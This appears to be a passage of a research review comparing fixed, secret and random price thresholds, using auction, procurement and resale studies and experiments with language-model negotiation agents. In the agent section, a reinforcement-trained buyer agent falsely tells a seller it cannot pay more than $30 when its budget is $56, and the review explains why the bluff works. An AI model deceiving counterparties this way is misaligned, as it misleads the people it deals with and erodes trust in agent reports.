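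None of these experiments compared a fixed threshold with one drawn afresh for each offer. The secret cap of $7.07 stayed the same for all 20 rounds, and the sellers knew it wouldn't change. That experiment therefore tests whether to reveal a fixed threshold, not whether to randomize it.

Experimenters also use random thresholds to learn the lowest price a seller would accept. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a seller states this price, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Her best strategy is to state her true minimum, as it would be against a sealed threshold that sets the sale price. In the pricing game, a seller whose ask is accepted receives that ask, so she has a reason to ask for more than her minimum. Results from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method therefore can't show how people price against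 a hidden random threshold in that game.

A direct test would pair each buyer with one seller whose cost is 20, tell the seller the rule, and compare a fixed threshold of 25 with a hidden threshold drawn at random from 20 to 100. In theory, the principal gains 75 with the fixed threshold and 20 with the random one. If sellers respond to the random threshold as the theory predicts, the fixed threshold would do worse only if nearly three-quarters of sellers refused to sell at 25.

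## Evidence from auctions, procurement and online haggling

An auction's reserve price works most like an acceptance threshold when only one bidder is willing to pay it. No competing bid pushes the price higher, so that bidder pays the reserve.

When an auction has several serious bidders, the runner-up's bid usually matters more than the reserve. The reserve can also affect which bidders take part, whereas the seller in the pricing game is already there. The seller usually sets the reserve, so the lessons have to be reversed for a buyer, whose low threshold corresponds to a seller's high reserve.

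### Pokémon cards on eBay

In *Public versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, Katkar and Reiley (2007) tested the effect of keeping a reserve price secret by selling 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards. One card in each pair had a public minimum bid of 30% of its book value, or about $2.30 on average. The other opened at five cents with a secret reserve of the same 30%. eBay told bidders that there was a reserve and whether the bidding had reached it, but not its amount. The two cards in a pair went on sale in different weeks, and the secret-reserve card went first in half of the pairs, so a general rise in demand could not explain a difference between the two formats.

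| | Public minimum | Secret reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Cards sold | 36 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Sold for exactly the reserve | 20 | 7 |
| Sold for more than the reserve | 16 | 16 |
| Bidders per card | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Bidders per card who offered at least the reserve | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Total revenue | $97.49 | $64.20 |

The secret reserve attracted more bidders, but most of them bid less than the seller would accept. In each format, 16 cards sold for more than the reserve, so the whole difference in sales came from cards that sold for exactly the reserve. Those auctions are the most like the pricing game, with one serious bidder and no competition to set the price. A bidder who sees a minimum of $2.30 can bid it, but if the reserve is secret, he has to keep raising his bid until the notice changes, which many bidders apparently didn't do.

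Katkar and Reiley also estimated that a secret reserve lowered the highest bid on the same card by about 63 cents, counting auctions that ended without a sale. Cards that sold averaged about $2.70 to $2.80 in both formats, so the seller earned less with a secret reserve mainly because fewer cards sold.

Katkar and Reiley set the reserves themselves, which makes their evidence on visibility unusually clean. However, the auctions also differed in their opening bids, since those with a secret reserve opened at five cents and those with a public minimum did not. The reserves were fixed numbers, so the experiment cannot show how bidders respond to a randomly drawn reserve. The cards were also cheap, and an earlier statistical study of eBay coin auctions by Bajari and Hortaçsu predicted that secret reserves would do better than public ones for sets worth more than $10. That prediction came from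 a model of bidding, not an experiment.

The same researchers found that many secret reserves were not firm. They wrote to the highest bidders in 171 auctions that had failed to reach the reserve, and 48 replied. Thirteen said the seller had later offered them the item, in seven cases for their own bid or less. With so few replies, the true rate could be quite different. Selling privately let the seller avoid eBay's commission. A bidder who expects a private offer has less reason to meet the reserve. Similarly, a seller has less reason to meet a buyer agent's threshold if the principal often overrides the agent.

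### Timber auctions that looked random

France's public forest office sells standing timber by sealed bid, with a secret reserve price. Li and Perrigne (2003), in *Timber Sale Auctions with Random Reserve Prices*, analysed these sales as though the reserve were a random draw. This is reasonable because bidders can't see the reserve, but it doesn't imply that the office sets it at random.

Andreyanov and Caoui (2022), in *Secret reserve prices by uninformed sellers*, examined 2,262 tracts of timber that the office offered in eastern France in autumn 2003. Their records included the reserve that the office had set before it opened the bids, which outsiders rarely see. The office always sold a tract when the highest bid was above this reserve, but it also sold about 40% of tracts for less than the reserve. It did so more often when more firms had bid, accepting 32% of the time with one bid and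 70% of the time with six or more.

Andreyanov and Caoui argue that the office was learning from the bids. It surveys around 200 tracts for each sale, and its estimates can be badly wrong. In one case they cite, the office announced 798 cubic metres of oak and the firm that felled the trees found 500. The winner pays a lump sum however much it cuts, so firms have good reason to inspect the trees themselves. If every firm bids less than expected, the tract is probably worse than the office thought, so it makes sense to accept a lower price.

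The losing bids also help the office interpret the highest one. If one firm bids far more than the rest, it probably has a special use for the timber, and the office should sell. If the bids are close together, the timber itself may be valuable, and the office has more reason to wait for another sale.

The office's decisions only partly fit this account. In state-owned forests, the office accepted less often when losing bids were higher, once the highest bid was taken into account, as the argument implies. But it accepted more often when losing bids were higher in forests owned by local communes, which supplied almost three-quarters of the tracts. Officials told Andreyanov and Caoui that they used the bids to revise their view of a tract, so learning probably played some part.

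### What learning from bids is worth

To estimate the value of this learning, Andreyanov and Caoui built a model in which a firm values a tract at *XY*. *Y* is the quality of the timber, which all the firms know, and *X* reflects the firm's own costs and products. The office sees only an appraisal *SY*, where *S* is its error, and sets an initial reserve of *X*₀*SY*, where *X*₀ reflects what an unsold tract is worth to it. In one version of the model, it then replaces this reserve with

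*X*₀[γ × average bid + (1 − γ) × *SY*],

where γ is the weight it gives to the bids. If γ is zero, it ignores them.

Bids and appraisals for the same tract both depend on *Y*, so how much they move together indicates how much *Y* varies. The remaining variation in the appraisals is error. Andreyanov and Caoui then used each bid to estimate the firm's valuation of the tract. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit, and they assumed that each firm chose the bid that best balanced the two. For tracts with three bidders, they estimated a standard deviation of 0.32 for timber quality and 0.24 for the office's error. Firms bid about 16% less than their valuations on average.

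They used these estimates to simulate other policies. Surplus in the table is the timber's value to whoever ends up with it, including the office if there is no sale.

| Policy | Revenue per tract | Surplus per tract | Tracts sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | €13,216 | €17,380 | 77% |
| Public reserve | €13,991 | €16,984 | 61% |
| No reserve | €12,919 | €17,850 | 100% |
| Public reserve with *Y* known | €13,961 | €18,164 | 85% |

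A public reserve brings in more money than the actual policy but leaves more timber unsold. The best learning rule gives the bids a weight of 87% in setting the reserve. It closes 84% of the gap in surplus between an ordinary public reserve and one set with full knowledge of the timber, but it earns 4.9% less than the ordinary public reserve because firms know that bidding less will lower the reserve they have to beat.

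This supports a secret, revisable reserve for a public office that wants timber to reach the firms that can use it best, but only if the office follows an ideal rule. In the simulations, the office's actual policy produces less surplus than selling every tract to the highest bidder. The comparison with a public reserve also assumes that the same firms would bid, and Andreyanov and Caoui acknowledge that an announced reserve could attract firms to some tracts and deter them from others.

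A principal who mainly wants a low price is like a seller who mainly wants revenue, and should announce a limit and keep to it. Learning from offers could still help a buyer agent that takes asks from several suppliers. If all of them ask more than expected for copper pipe, the price of copper has probably risen, and a threshold based on last month's price will be too low. With only one supplier, the agent has nothing to compare a high ask with.

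The timber auctions also give reason for caution about inferring randomness in other markets. A trader who refuses an offer one week and accepts a worse one the next may have learned something that an observer can't see. To show that the trader used a lottery, a researcher would need to know what information the trader had and find that it didn't explain the decisions. The use of secret reserves for art, wine or oil leases is therefore not evidence that experienced traders find lotteries profitable.

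### A buyer's limit on gasoline

In procurement, the buyer sets a limit on the price it will pay. Andreyanov and Caoui note that the OECD advises against publishing this limit for public works, but Russian public bodies announce theirs when buying gasoline. *Setting Reserve Prices in Repeated Procurement Auctions* (Atmaca, Camboni and colleagues, 2025) covers about 70,000 of these gasoline auctions from 2011 to 2013. The average limit was 29.3 roubles per litre, while the market price was 27.9. About half of the auctions had only one participating firm, which makes them much closer to the pricing game than most auctions are.

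Atmaca and colleagues asked whether buyers set lower limits after dealing with a supplier and learning about its costs. They adjusted each limit for the market price, volume and other contract features. For each pair of buyer and supplier, they compared the buyer's average limit in the auctions that supplier won with the buyer's average across all its suppliers. The limit was significantly lower for 294 of 8,527 pairs, or 3.4%. A test at the 5% level can flag that many pairs by chance. A second method that adjusted for pairs with few purchases flagged a similar number.

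In the flagged pairs, the adjusted limit fell from 0.81 roubles per litre below average at the first recorded purchase to 0.96 below at the second and 1.06 below at later ones. In the other pairs, it rose by about 0.08 roubles. Atmaca and colleagues interpret the fall as buyers using what they learned from earlier contracts. About three-quarters of the eventual discount was already there before the buyer had any recorded contract with that supplier. These figures leave out pairs that traded in the first six months of the data, to reduce the chance that a "first" purchase was really part of an older relationship.

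Another explanation is that low limits select cheap suppliers, because firms with high costs stay away. The same low-cost firm will then keep winning when limits are low, even if the buyer has learned nothing about it. Atmaca and colleagues point out that most of these suppliers also won auctions without a discount, which makes a permanent cost difference between suppliers less likely. But a supplier could still be cheap for one particular buyer, perhaps because its petrol stations are nearby.

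Suppliers in the flagged pairs had about 20% better odds of winning their buyer's auctions. The buyers also paid less, by about 1.7% of the market price. This comparison holds the announced limit constant, so the lower limit can't explain the saving. The saving fits better with these suppliers being cheaper.

In the same data, prices were about 0.44 roubles lower for each rouble the announced limit was lower, after allowing for the number of bidders and other features of the auction. A seller who knew it was the only bidder would charge the full limit, so its price would fall by the whole rouble, but firms submitting sealed bids may not have known that nobody else was bidding. Buyers may also have set lower limits where gasoline was cheaper for reasons the data don't capture, so the 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of what lowering a limit would save.

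Atmaca and colleagues explain their results with a model of a buyer who knows one supplier's cost but not its rival's. The buyer should set its limit either at the known cost, which leaves that supplier no profit, or below it, in the hope that the rival is cheaper. This extends the low fixed threshold for a known cost to two suppliers.

The advice is riskier if the buyer learns the cost from the supplier's own bids, because a supplier who expects this will bid higher in early auctions to avoid a tight limit later. Atmaca and colleagues think suppliers are unlikely to plan ahead like this for contracts averaging about €5,800, but a supplier that prices with software could do so even for small contracts. Every limit in their data was public, so the study is evidence about how to choose a fixed threshold, not about whether to hide or randomize it.

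### A promise to buy

Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied a different kind of commitment on Mercari, a Japanese resale platform. Buyers there could ask for a discount in the public comments below an item. A seller who agreed lowered the listed price, but the buyer did not have to buy the item. Among 12,451 listings of used iPhone 7s from 2020 and 2021, buyers did not go through with 37% of the offers that sellers had accepted.

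About 41% of buyers' offers included a promise to pay immediately. Sellers were 27 percentage points more likely to accept these offers than offers without it that asked for the same discount. Asking for a discount about 20 percentage points smaller would have improved a buyer's chances by the same amount. Buyers who made the promise were also nine percentage points less likely to walk away, so the promise was informative.

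Kuno compared messages that buyers chose to write and adjusted only for the size of the discount. Buyers who promised immediate payment may have been more polite or had better records, which could also have influenced sellers. The explanation is still plausible, because a buyer who keeps looking at other phones may find a cheaper one, so the seller wants a higher price to make up for the risk of being left waiting.

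A promise to pay immediately commits the buyer to complete the purchase at the agreed price, but not to refuse a higher one. A buyer who promises to pay 12,000 yen immediately may still be willing to pay 13,000. The promise makes accepting the offer more valuable to the seller, whereas a low threshold means the seller gains nothing by asking for more. A buyer agent could make both commitments, but Kuno's data can't show whether sellers would believe a commitment to refuse higher prices.

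A promise to buy that helps one buyer may not help buyers as a group. Kuno estimated a model of the market and used it to simulate a rule requiring every buyer to complete the purchase once a seller accepted their offer. Sellers no longer lost time to buyers who disappeared, so they held out for more, and list prices rose by 281 yen, or about 2%. Sellers gained 267 yen per listing on average, while each buyer lost 195 yen because prices were higher and buyers could no longer keep searching while they negotiated.

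The exact amounts deserve little weight. For a phone listed at about 14,500 yen, the model's estimates put a quarter of buyers' valuations above 52,000 yen and another quarter below minus 25,000 yen. Kuno calls the lower part of this range imprecise. The model also assumes that buyers and sellers know each other's valuations. The direction of the result is easier to believe, because sellers have an obvious reason to raise prices when buyers give up the right to leave.

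### Car dealers who hold firm

Huang (2020), in *When to haggle, when to hold firm?*, compared haggling with fixed prices from the seller's side. Car dealers have traditionally haggled, but over about two decades many large dealerships, including the biggest chains, adopted fixed prices. Huang estimated what used-car dealers would earn under each approach. The data contained only list prices, so Huang had to estimate the negotiated discounts with a model, and the results depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

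Dealers generally seemed to use the approach that was more profitable for them. Holding firm was more likely to be the better choice for dealers who carried many models and had more market power because customers thought their cars were better. Riley and Zeckhauser's shopkeeper always does best by holding firm, but he meets customers one at a time and his pricing doesn't affect who comes in. Huang's dealers compete for customers, and a dealer with nothing special to offer can lose them by refusing to bargain.

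Similarly, a large customer that pays promptly can probably hold to a low threshold more easily than a small one, because suppliers lose more by turning it away. Huang did not study buyers, so this is only an analogy. The more direct lesson is that many large car dealers have fixed prices, so a buyer agent whose threshold is below those prices won't be able to buy from them.

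## Experiments with AI agents and the design of real ones

A buyer agent built on a language model usually gets its threshold as a sentence in its instructions, such as a maximum budget. The experiments below show how agents treat a budget, how much sellers can learn about it, and what happens when one part of an agent's behavior is random. None of them compared buyer agents that had a fixed price threshold with buyer agents that had a random one, so they can't directly settle which is better.

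### A budget treated as a target

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer agent to bargain over products from a dataset of Amazon prices. In one example, a beauty product had a list price of $70 and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the agent opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, the agent went straight to $56. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, told the seller it could go no higher, and bought the product for $30.

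The buyer learned from many practice negotiations, with scores used to make successful behavior more likely. For a completed purchase, the score was the buyer's share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, for example, buying at $35 would score 0.75. Failing to agree scored zero, and offering more than the budget scored −1. The buyer and seller were both versions of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, but only the buyer learned.

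The table shows the results for 128 products that the agent had not seen in training, with four negotiations for each.

| Buyer agent | Purchases completed | Share of the gap kept when it bought | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 92% | 44% | 0% |

The trained agent did well partly by bluffing. It claimed it could not pay more than $30 when its budget was $56. The bluff worked because the seller didn't know the budget and had not learned to doubt such claims. Nothing committed the agent to its $30 threshold, and any purchase below the budget scored more than no purchase, so its best response to a final ask of $55 would be to accept. A seller who understood this and knew the budget would ask for about $55.

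Bluffing was also less effective against firmer sellers. Counting failed negotiations, the trained agent averaged 0.77 against the seller it had trained with and 0.41 against GPT-5.4. It averaged 0.12 against a seller told to refuse nearly every offer, although GPT-5.4 scored about zero as the buyer against that same seller.

A principal could use the same training to enforce a low threshold by entering $30 as the budget, so that the penalty applies to any offer above $30. But the limit could lower sellers' prices only if sellers knew about it. Sellers who didn't know might walk away from the low offers. Early in training, the offers from Liu and colleagues' agent fell so low that sellers often walked away, and it completed fewer purchases than at any other stage.

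The last column of the table also shows why a written budget is a weak safeguard. GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget in 512 negotiations, but even if those negotiations were independent, its true rate of breaches could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, a firm placing 10,000 orders could expect about 60 breaches. A separate program that blocks payments above the threshold is safer.

### What a shopping conversation gives away

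A seller that can infer a buyer's budget doesn't need to see it. In the headphone experiment by Alavi and Nozari, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader who estimated the most the buyer would pay. The store stocked five pairs priced from $49.99 to $399.99, and the seller could offer up to 10% off. Each conversation lasted at most four rounds. The table shows the average estimates, each from 60 conversations.

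| Most the consumer would pay | Estimate when the agent had a description | Estimate when the agent had a confidential budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The estimates from descriptions were mostly too high, so a seller that charged those amounts would lose many sales, but it could correct for this by scaling them down. Suppose a seller with no costs meets one consumer of each type. If it must charge everyone the same price, it can collect at most $600. If it charges just under 77% of each average estimate from the descriptions, it loses only the $50 consumer and collects about $1,090. With confidential budgets, the best such rule adds 8% to each estimate and collects only about $670. This calculation ignores the variation between conversations, so a real seller would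 do less well, but it indicates how much more valuable the descriptions are.

The agent revealed how much its customer would pay by the way it compared products. When it shopped for a graduate student, it spent time on whether a pair at $89.99 was worth $40 more than one at $49.99. When it shopped for an audiophile, it asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $399.99. After Alavi and Nozari removed every word about money from the customer descriptions, each extra dollar of willingness to pay still raised the estimate by 85 cents. The average estimate for the $50 student rose from $88 to $142, because the agent no longer knew that the student was on a tight budget.

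The consumers behind these figures were invented. Alavi and Nozari decided that a consultant who travels often would pay $200 and an audiophile $500, and the model's estimates may simply reflect the same assumptions about such people. When they wrote three different descriptions of a consumer who would pay $300, the average estimates ranged from $290 to $480. Real consumers with the same job and hobbies presumably differ at least as much in what they would pay.

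Alavi and Nozari suggest passing the consumer's description through an intermediary that turns it into a generic request, changing the description between sessions, or pooling consumers so no seller can link a conversation to one person. They did not test these ideas, and each would make it harder for the agent to find what the consumer wants.

If a low threshold were believable, the seller could still learn what the consumer would pay but could not use that knowledge, as in Schelling's house bet.

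### Sellers trained to find the highest budget

A largely overlapping team also trained a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The seller had one product and three potential buyers, who couldn't see each other's conversations. Each buyer had a hidden budget in a different range: 40% to 55%, 65% to 80%, or 100% to 115% of the list price. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any buyer, so it had to choose which buyers to pursue. Its score was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. The buyers had already been trained to bargain in the team's earlier work.

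One product had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The buyers' budgets were $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, and all three opened at around $10. The trained seller told each of them in turn that it couldn't go below $34.99. The buyer with the largest budget raised its offer to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. Before training, the same model had talked to only one buyer and sold the product for $19.

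The trained seller did much better than larger models in 256 negotiations over products it had not seen before. Liu and colleagues also tested it with five buyers, with budgets between 40% and 115% of the list price.

| Seller | Three buyers: sales completed | Three buyers: share of the gap earned per sale | Five buyers: sales completed | Five buyers: share of the gap earned per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
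| Qwen3-30B before training | 36% | 5% | 74% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 83% | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 68% | 18% | 95% | 42% |

With three buyers, one of them could always afford the list price, so a seller could safely hold out for nearly that much. With five, the chance that at least one can afford it is only about 67%, if the budgets are independent. The trained seller completed fewer sales than GPT-5.1 with five buyers, but its average score was still higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.40.

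Each buyer's budget in this experiment was a fixed threshold, set at the most the buyer could pay, and the experiment blocked higher bids. The seller never saw the budgets, but it found the highest one by asking for a high price and watching who raised their offer. When buyers in the second test chose their own opening offers, the buyer with the largest budget made the highest one 64% of the time. Even a buyer that haggles well can reveal a lot about its limit before it agrees to anything.

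Competition from other buyers limits how low a useful threshold can be. In the example, the seller's cost was $18.75, but it could have sold to another buyer for as much as $25.83. With a threshold of $20, the winning buyer might therefore have lost the sale to that other buyer. If the seller had known and believed that the winning buyer's limit was $26, its best choice would have been to sell at that price, and the buyer would have saved $6.50.

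### How the division depends on the model

The same threshold may work differently against different sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a game where both sides know that each unit costs the seller 30 and that the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. At the best quantity, their combined gain is about 2,160 if demand is high and 960 if it is low, assuming normally distributed demand.

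The full study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 in which a model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while fully rational players would have needed 1.25. The buyer's share of the gain varied greatly with the company that made the model.

| Maker of both agents | Buyer's average share | Range across its three models |
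|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38% to 42% |
| Google | 50% | 44% to 54% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 53% to 91% |

At the average shares, the difference between OpenAI and Alibaba models is worth about 650 to the buyer when demand is high. Alibaba's strongest model also conceded the most as a seller against other companies' models, keeping 27% of the gain. A buyer facing that seller might get a low price without any commitment, so a low threshold would be more useful against a seller that holds out for more.

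The agents' instructions mattered even more than the model. They gave each agent both sides' discount factors, which measure patience. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that came from the factors the researchers varied. It also has a large effect in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard formula, which assumes that the players know everything about each other. If the buyer makes the first offer, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 gets about 16% of the gain against a seller whose factor is 0.9. If they swap discount factors, the buyer gets about 94%.

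A principal in a hurry could therefore benefit from an agent that bargains as if it were patient. Schelling saw the same advantage in sending a representative who can't concede. But the sellers in the experiment were told as fact how patient the buyer was, so the result shows only that AI sellers respond to such information when they take it as true. A real seller would have reason to doubt a buyer that describes itself as patient.

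Weaker models were also less reliable. The weakest model from each company took part in deals that left one side with a loss 19.2% of the time, although agents were instructed to reject such deals. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the strongest.

In another test, *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 agents each negotiate 1,800 times with a simulated trader. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain from the deal they kept. The study separately scored negotiations where no deal was possible, since reaching agreement there is a mistake.

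Their distinction matters when testing buyer agents with thresholds, because a company that judges its agents by completed purchases can choose the worse one. In the earlier example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent with the best threshold completes only half of the purchases, while an agent with a threshold of 100 completes them all but gains the principal nothing.

The simulated trader in this test follows a preset policy that reacts to offers and messages but doesn't look for the most profitable response to a buyer's acceptance rule. The test can therefore measure how well an agent bargains with that trader, but not how much a published threshold would lower a seller's price.

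### A random reasoning budget

Of these experiments, *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) comes closest to testing randomization. It varied how much text a buyer agent could generate to reason about an offer. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could buy one of two subscriptions or neither. Each seller chose one of three monthly markups and one of three ways to describe its fees. All the descriptions were accurate, but some required more arithmetic.

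A seller can profit from a buyer agent's mistake. In one case, the first of two subscriptions was worth 288 to the buyer and cost 166.8 in total, for a gain of 121.2. The second was worth 348 and cost 288, for a smaller gain of 60. An agent that used a calculator did the arithmetic correctly, but it misread the fees and left out some of the charges. It got totals of 129 and 162, which led it to choose the second subscription.

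Ning limited the reasoning to 256, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The random version used the 8,192-token limit 22.7% of the time and the 256-token limit otherwise, with odds chosen to roughly match the computing used under the 1,024-token limit. Sellers knew the odds but had to set their terms before the limit was drawn, much as they would against a hidden random threshold.

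The random version involved no new conversations. For each combination of seller choices, Ning took the weighted average of the results already measured at the short and long limits. Ning then calculated which combinations, including ones coordinated by a shared signal, neither seller would want to depart from. The last column of the table shows the consumer's average gain in the worst of these outcomes.

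| Reasoning limit | Best option chosen | Computing used | Consumer's gain after sellers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 30% | 399 | −61.7 |
| 1,024 tokens | 50% | 1,226 | −14.3 |
| 8,192 tokens | 87% | 3,801 | −4.3 |
| Random, 256 or 8,192 | 43% | 1,172 | −48.1 |

The random limit did much worse than the fixed middle one, partly for a reason unrelated to how sellers responded. Increasing the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens helped a lot for little extra computing, so using the middle limit every time was better than alternating between extremes. Even with every combination of seller choices weighted equally, the consumer gained 8.6 less with the random limit, before computing costs. The difference grew to 33.8 after sellers responded. Misleading offers still worked most of the time when the agent had the low limit, so occasional careful reading did not make them unprofitable.

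These figures come from only 12 scenarios and one small model. When Ning repeatedly resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices, the random limit's disadvantage ranged from 0.6 to 40.6. A pilot with four scenarios had favored the random limit by 47, although the setup changed afterwards.

A random reasoning limit also differs from a random price threshold in how the agent treats a good offer. An agent with a threshold of 25 deliberately refuses a price of 60 for an item worth 100, because sellers who expect the refusal may lower their prices. Ning's agent has no such commitment to refuse profitable purchases. It tries to accept whatever is best for the consumer, and a shorter limit only makes it worse at finding it, so sellers gain from its mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding a random choice from sellers doesn't automatically protect a buyer,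 but it can't show whether a random threshold would beat a fixed one.

Ning's main experiment is more directly relevant to designing buyer agents. Over 48 scenarios, an agent with a calculator chose the best option 84% of the time, while an agent that was given the correct total prices but compared them itself did so 69% of the time. In the calculated outcomes after sellers responded, however, the consumer gained 53.1 with the less accurate agent and 32.9 with the calculator agent. Sellers added a monthly markup of 4 when facing the calculator agent and none with the other.

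The ranking is uncertain, since resampling the scenarios gave differences from −13.3 to 33.8. Neither seller was an actual agent that adjusted its prices, and they could choose from only a few markups. Even so, the result shows how a buyer agent that chooses better from a fixed list of offers could lead sellers to make worse offers. Comparisons of acceptance thresholds should therefore let sellers respond to each one.

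### When the seller can see a spending limit

A principal who lets an agent pay on its own needs a spending limit as protection against errors and theft. Companies are building payment systems for this purpose, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. How a signed spending limit affects prices depends on whether the merchant sees it before quoting a price and whether the agent can exceed it.

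Suppose the item is worth 100 to the principal and costs the seller 20. The buyer agent has a binding price limit and accepts any price up to it. A seller who doesn't see the limit asks for 60.

| Spending limit | Seller sees it before asking | Ask | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | No | 60 | 0, because the agent refuses |
| 25 | Yes | 25 | 75 |

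A visible limit at the item's full value is the worst case. If every seller sees a limit of 100, even those who would have asked for 60 have a reason to ask for 100, which leaves the principal no gain. A hidden limit of 25 also gains nothing here, but the principal keeps its money and can try another seller, who might ask for less.

This could easily happen by accident. Someone who sets a spending limit for safety doesn't want to block a worthwhile purchase, so they would naturally set it at the most they would ever pay. To get a low price, they should instead show merchants a limit only a little above the seller's likely cost. A system that sends merchants the safety limit therefore weakens the buyer's bargaining position. It would be better to share the safety limit only between the principal and the payment provider, and to show merchants only the acceptance threshold.

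Showing the limit only at payment doesn't affect the price of that purchase, because the merchant has already set it. But the merchant can keep a record of the limit, and if an agent buys at 60 with a visible limit of 100, the merchant has a good reason to ask for more on the next order.

A signature can prove that the principal authorized the agent to spend up to 25, but not that the principal will refuse to authorize 60 tomorrow, so it doesn't by itself make the limit binding for bargaining. The limit can lower a seller's price only if the payment provider rejects anything above 25 and it takes the principal time or trouble to raise the limit or pay another way.

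### A direct test with AI agents

The test proposed earlier for people compares a fixed threshold of 25 with a hidden one drawn uniformly from 20 to 100. It would be cheap to run with AI agents. A language model would play the seller, and a short program would decide whether to buy, so the buyer couldn't break its rule. If sellers behaved as the theory predicts, 100 runs with each threshold would be more than enough to see the difference.

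The experimenter could also vary whether the seller receives the buyer's rule as a plain claim, a record of past refusals, or code it can read. If sellers ask for 25 only when they see the code, a claim alone isn't enough to make the threshold believable. The test should use models from several companies, given how differently they divide the gain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

Another version of the experiment could train a separate seller against each rule. An untrained model might ask for 60 out of habit, or refuse to sell at 25 because the price seems unfair, regardless of which price is most profitable. After enough training, the sellers' asks would show whether the low threshold still worked against sellers that had learned to exploit it.
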